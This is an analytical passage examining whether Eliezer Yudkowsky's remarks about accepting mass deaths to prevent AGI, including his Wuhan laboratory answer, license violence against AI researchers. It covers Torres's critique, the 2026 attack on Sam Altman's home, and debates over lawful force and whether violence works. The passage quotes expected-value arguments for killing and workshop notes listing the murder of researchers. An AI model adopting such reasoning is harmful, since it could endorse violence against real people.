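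Yudkowsky gave no such reason in the reply. A decoupled reading is also harder to justify for him than for a philosopher comparing two outcomes, because the asker had used the word "allowed", which concerns what people may do. A sentence saying that nobody should start such a war would have removed much of the ambiguity. He added a similar caveat in an exchange that Torres quotes in Truthdig. He said there that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy their existence, but insisted that nobody faces this choice.

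Several LessWrong readers disagreed with Ngo's diagnosis. One thought the trouble was limited working memory. In this reader's view, many people who are told that X would imply Y lose track of the connection and hear both X and Y as assertions. People need to know how deterrence and red lines work to understand the sentence about nuclear exchange in TIME, and those who don't will replace it with something simpler and crazier. This reader agreed that a short lecture on international relations would have helped there, but thought that always simplifying would be catastrophic, since nobody can make AI safe without discussing complicated things.

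Ngo replied that Yudkowsky could easily have avoided the problem. He said that "run some risk" could mean many things, and that most smart people would have realized after five minutes' thought that the nuclear sentences were the ones to fix. Another person pointed out that the article does not mention deterrence in that sentence, so a reader who fills it in is also relying on context. One commenter doubted that norms had much to do with the dispute, arguing that people who don't think doom is certain object to going this far, however well Yudkowsky phrases it.

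That last point also applies to the reply. Better wording could have ruled out the first-strike reading, but the commenter who preserved the reply would still have objected to accepting deaths to prevent AGI.

Yudkowsky did not think he was free to stay silent. He made the joke about his magic powers after a Twitter user predicted an endless cycle of "gotcha" questions and shocked reactions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears about AI, had some sympathy and compared him to a chatbot whose users try every possible prompt to get something awful out of it. He doubted that any human would look good under that treatment. He also denied that Yudkowsky had ever called for any use of nuclear weapons, including first use.

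Mowshowitz did not think it was wise or good for the planet to answer every hypothetical, since people design some of them mainly to create something to attack. He would have said nothing in response to many of the same questions. He thought at least two of the answers were "both importantly incorrect and importantly unwise to say", even for someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view of the danger, and that others were correct but should have stayed off the internet. He deliberately did not quote the worst examples, so it is unknown whether this reply was one of the two.

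## Whether such reasoning licenses violence

Even critics who accept that Yudkowsky opposes a nuclear first strike still argue that if he would accept billions of deaths to prevent AGI, he has no grounds for rejecting much smaller acts of violence, such as bombing a laboratory or killing a researcher.

The critics still have to show that Yudkowsky's reasons for accepting deaths in a war would also be reasons for an individual to kill. Someone can think the Second World War was worth fighting, even though tens of millions of people died, without thinking that private citizens may shoot the owners of arms factories.

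### Torres's argument

In Truthdig, Torres criticizes both Yudkowsky and the wider "TESCREAL" movements, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres treats them as one bundle, whose believers hope that "enhanced" posthumans will colonize space and run computer simulations full of happy digital people. Torres thinks people can easily come to justify atrocities that protect such a future if they expect it to have near-infinite value and judge acts by their total consequences, as utilitarians do.

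An act that lowers the risk of extinction very slightly can outweigh billions of deaths if 10^16 future lives are at stake, which is Bostrom's figure. The same arithmetic gives equal weight to the death of a person in a war, a researcher murdered at home, and a critic who seems to be an obstacle.

Torres began to worry in 2018, while still part of the movement, after reading Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons*. The example about the president and the lunatic in Germany comes from that book. Häggström was broadly sympathetic to longtermism, but the idea that politicians might take Bostrom's calculations literally made him "extremely uneasy". It reminded him of the saying about breaking eggs to make an omelette, which people have used to excuse "a bit of genocide or so". Torres's warnings were still hypothetical in 2021. By 2023 the movement had billions of dollars and political access, Yudkowsky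 had published the TIME article and the reply, and Torres feared that political leaders "or perhaps some lone wolves" would act on Yudkowsky's words.

The German scenario differs greatly from what Yudkowsky advocates, though Torres calls the two "eerily similar". Häggström's president deliberately kills a whole country to remove a one-in-a-million danger, which makes sense only if future people outweigh everyone alive. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is above 95%, and wants a conventional strike on one building despite the risk that the other side escalates. At 95%, counting only the people alive today would already permit more than seven billion deaths. His case therefore depends less on the near-infinite future than Torres suggests, and more on his confidence about AI. Torres, who accuses him of extraordinary overconfidence, could answer that this is not reassuring, because reasoning by totals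 turns a mistaken estimate into a reason to kill.

Torres also had the minutes of an invitation-only AI safety workshop held in Berkeley in late 2022. Someone there had proposed "be Ted Kaczynski" as a solution, referring to the American who killed three people with mail bombs, and someone had listed killing all AI researchers as a strategy. Torres concedes that it isn't clear how serious they were. Participants noted that such acts could be "harmful for AI governance", and that a world without AGI would miss out on good things. Both objections concern consequences, and Torres reports no one objecting that murder is wrong. MIRI was not directly involved, though Yudkowsky reportedly went to a party afterward.

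### The Wuhan answer

Torres has better evidence about Yudkowsky himself. Someone asked him whether he would have supported bombing the center in Wuhan that was studying pathogens in 2019. He put the chance that it had killed a few million people at "roughly 50%," referring to the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. If he could bomb it secretly, he wrote, "I probably do and then throw up a lot." He said he would not do it if people were going to see it, because nobody would know why he had done it and he would lose credibility on AGI.

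This is the hardest of his statements to defend against the second charge. In February 2023 he had said that he favored, in principle, using police or even military force to shut down laboratories working on superpathogens. But a secret bombing by one man is not police action, and the only reason he gave against an open bombing was the damage to his credibility.

He didn't need to assume a near-infinite future to reach that conclusion. A 50% chance of saving three million people is worth 1.5 million lives in expectation, far more than the number of people in a laboratory.

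Yudkowsky mentioned a "hypothetical time machine", so he was imagining that he already knew about the pandemic, whereas anyone who attacks an AI company has only a forecast. This only partly excuses him, because even with the time machine he was only half sure that the laboratory was to blame.

### The accelerationists and the attack of April 2026

Accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and oppose pauses or bans, use the charge mostly to get people to stop predicting doom, whereas Torres wants people to give up the utopia. In 2023 Mike Solana, the editor of the technology publication Pirate Wires, argued that people who warn about AI would get someone killed. He also argued that they did not believe their own warnings, since otherwise they would be killing people themselves. Both claims could be true if the leaders are insincere and some of their followers are not. But in making the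 second claim, Solana assumes that killing people would help, which Yudkowsky denies.

Three years later, on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set a gate on fire, and Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that nobody was injured. Authorities accuse a 20-year-old Texan of the attack and say he went to OpenAI's headquarters within an hour and threatened to burn it down. According to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), he pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges.

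The most detailed account of the case comes from ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the defendant had written about opposing AI companies and was carrying a list of their executives' names and addresses. His lawyer attributes his behavior to acute psychosis. On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. In that account, neither side mentioned Yudkowsky or the reply.

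Alexander Campbell's essay *The "Rational" Conclusion* appeared after the attack. Campbell makes a more careful objection than Solana, which is that the usual argument against such attacks depends on whether they work, not on violence being wrong.

Some leaders of AI companies also believe in the danger, however. Casey Newton pointed out in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* that Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015. In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody concludes from this that they favor violence against AI companies, though their estimates of the danger may be much lower than Yudkowsky's. People can also commit violence over AI without believing it will cause extinction. Days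 before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center project, and left a note reading "no data centers."

### Lawful and unlawful force

Yudkowsky had begun to answer the charge before he wrote the reply. On 30 March 2023, the day after the article appeared in TIME, he added a note about people who had described his proposed treaty as a call for violence. He wrote that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and guards shoot those who try to escape. He added that a treaty anyone intends to enforce may lead to sanctions "that will starve families" or to war.

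Yudkowsky thought an honest writer should state the force his treaty would require. He took this from George Orwell, who saw that totalitarian governments hid mass graves behind euphemisms so that nobody would ask whether the policy was worth it, and from the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who thought it undignified for unarmed citizens to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who protect them. Critics were free to argue that the treaty did not justify that force, and he said he had been frank partly to help them do so.

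Yudkowsky also conceded in the note that threatening such things and never having to do them is "not very morally distinct" from doing them. This makes his position harder to defend, because he can't excuse the airstrikes by saying he expects never to need them.

He then distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He opposes the zoning rules that stop people from building homes, and he accepts that police ultimately enforce them with guns, but he would not shoot a city councilor over them. He did not claim that lawful force is always right and unlawful force always wrong. He wrote that one could make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt.

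That exception matters because Brown fought an evil that the law protected. Someone who thinks AI companies are legally preparing to kill everyone could claim to be in Brown's position, and the note contains no argument against that claim.

Yudkowsky defined lawful force more fully three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, as force that people can predict and avoid because it comes from a short list of sources whose rules they can learn. A peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest lives under an unjust law, but at least knows how to avoid being killed. Yudkowsky applied this to Altman by name. He wants Altman to fear force only from his own country, state, county and city, and to be able to avoid even that by not building superintelligence.

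Some LessWrong readers doubted that this separates states from everyone else. One agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but saw no argument that only states can provide it. This reader argued that the English Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms the king was violating, not because it was already part of the state. A reader in Russia wrote that some laws there are drafted so that everyone breaks them, which lets the government punish whomever it likes. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to a "high-functioning ideal state", so the Russian case doesn't contradict it, but it remains unclear what his treaty would mean for people living under such a government.

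These objections do little to defend whoever attacked Altman's house, because Altman had no way to learn the attacker's rules and stay safe by following them. The objections do show that predictability makes the moral difference in Yudkowsky's distinction, and that being a state is neither necessary nor sufficient for being predictable.

The definition causes more trouble for the reply. A government can avoid an airstrike by not building the datacenter. But if the strike leads to a nuclear exchange, most of the dead would be people who had no say in the datacenter and could not have avoided the force by obeying any law. Yudkowsky's distinction can justify threatening a government that builds the datacenter, but the deaths he was asked about need some other justification.

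### Whether violence would work

In the 2026 essay Yudkowsky also argued that individual violence cannot prevent extinction, whatever its morality. A ban has to hold everywhere, he argued, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would also kill people in California, so shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would move to other companies. If the government ruined one company, the others would buy its share of Nvidia's chips. No single researcher holds the secret either. If the one about to make the next advance died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

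Yudkowsky compared the would-be attacker to a parent whose child has terminal cancer and who wonders how certain the diagnosis must be before killing puppies is justified. The certainty doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. One reader thought this comparison was unfair to the attacker's reasoning. The reader argued that Altman has some influence on AI, so an attacker is more like someone who kills smokers to reduce cancer.

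Campbell's objection applies here, because an argument that violence fails seems to imply that it would be fine if it succeeded. A LessWrong commenter reports that when people put this to Yudkowsky, he answered "no I didn't say that" and linked to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. In that 2008 essay, he argued that people should keep certain rules even when breaking them seems to serve the greater good, because human brains evolved to find noble reasons for selfish acts. He therefore has a principle against violence that doesn't depend on the odds of success in each case, but it is difficult to reconcile with what he wrote about Wuhan.

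Yudkowsky also had a reason to argue that violence doesn't work, because a person considering an attack may already have decided that they must set morality aside. He was addressing that reader when he wrote, "Even if you throw away all your morals, that doesn't make it work." Still, he could have made the moral argument too, as Newton did in Platformer when he called the violence "morally wrong, and completely ineffectual." The commenter who reported Yudkowsky's answer thought that long explanations of why terrorism fails frighten ordinary people, who expect to hear simply that it is wrong.

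If only lives count, then under the earlier formula, which includes only people now alive, a killing would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in eight billion. To rule it out, Yudkowsky has to show that violence achieves nothing or makes matters worse, not just that it achieves very little. But he concedes that shutting down some research would gain "slightly more time". One commenter thought a few months could be valuable if they allowed a treaty or a breakthrough in safety. Another answered that political violence makes the necessary coalition harder to build.

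Yudkowsky makes the same point about backlash, which is the more important half of his case. He wrote that movements lose the sympathy of the public and politicians when they turn violent, and he saw a sign of this in some accelerationists taunting their opponents for not being violent. He cited no particular study. A commenter who had reviewed the research gave an 80% probability that violent protests don't work and 90% that peaceful ones do, but only 40% that violent ones backfire. Others suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish findings that violence works, or that successful violent movements rewrite their history. The studies concern protests, and their findings may not apply to an attack on one executive.

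The evidence therefore favors Yudkowsky's conclusion, but no study could bring the chance that it is wrong anywhere near one in eight billion. A firm refusal to kill has to rest on a rule like the one in his 2008 essay rather than on a new calculation each time.

### How critics have quoted the reply

The reply has played a small part in this debate. Only Torres and the LessWrong commenter are known to have quoted it, both in 2023. The commenter used it in the argument over nuclear war. Torres used it in the moral case against TESCREAL, writing that Yudkowsky would allow more than eight billion deaths "for the sake of" reaching the stars. But Yudkowsky had been asked about preventing AGI, and he mentioned the stars as something survivors could still hope for. Torres's version makes it look as if Yudkowsky would accept the deaths to reach a utopia, when he would accept them at least as much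 to prevent everyone from dying.

VICE, the Effective Altruism Forum writer and Pessimists Archive criticized only the TIME article. Pessimists Archive did so the week the article came out, when the reply was at most a few days old.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published in September 2025, and Torres reviewed it in October, again in Truthdig. The review opened with Yudkowsky's failed predictions, such as a singularity in 2021 and death by nanotechnology before 2010. The review's charge about thermonuclear war concerns the book, so the charge does not depend on the deleted post.

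In 2026 a reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* searched for the origin of the phrase "nuking datacenters" and instead found a remark Yudkowsky had made on a podcast in early 2023. He had wondered how the world might reach a treaty under which the United States and China "would both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if it built too large a GPU cluster. The remark is closer to first use of nuclear weapons than anything in the reply. The reader added that Yudkowsky had been speaking off the cuff and had since retracted the remark in a post on X. Judging by its status number, that post went up at 19:58 UTC on 1 April 2023, the same day Torres gives for the reply.
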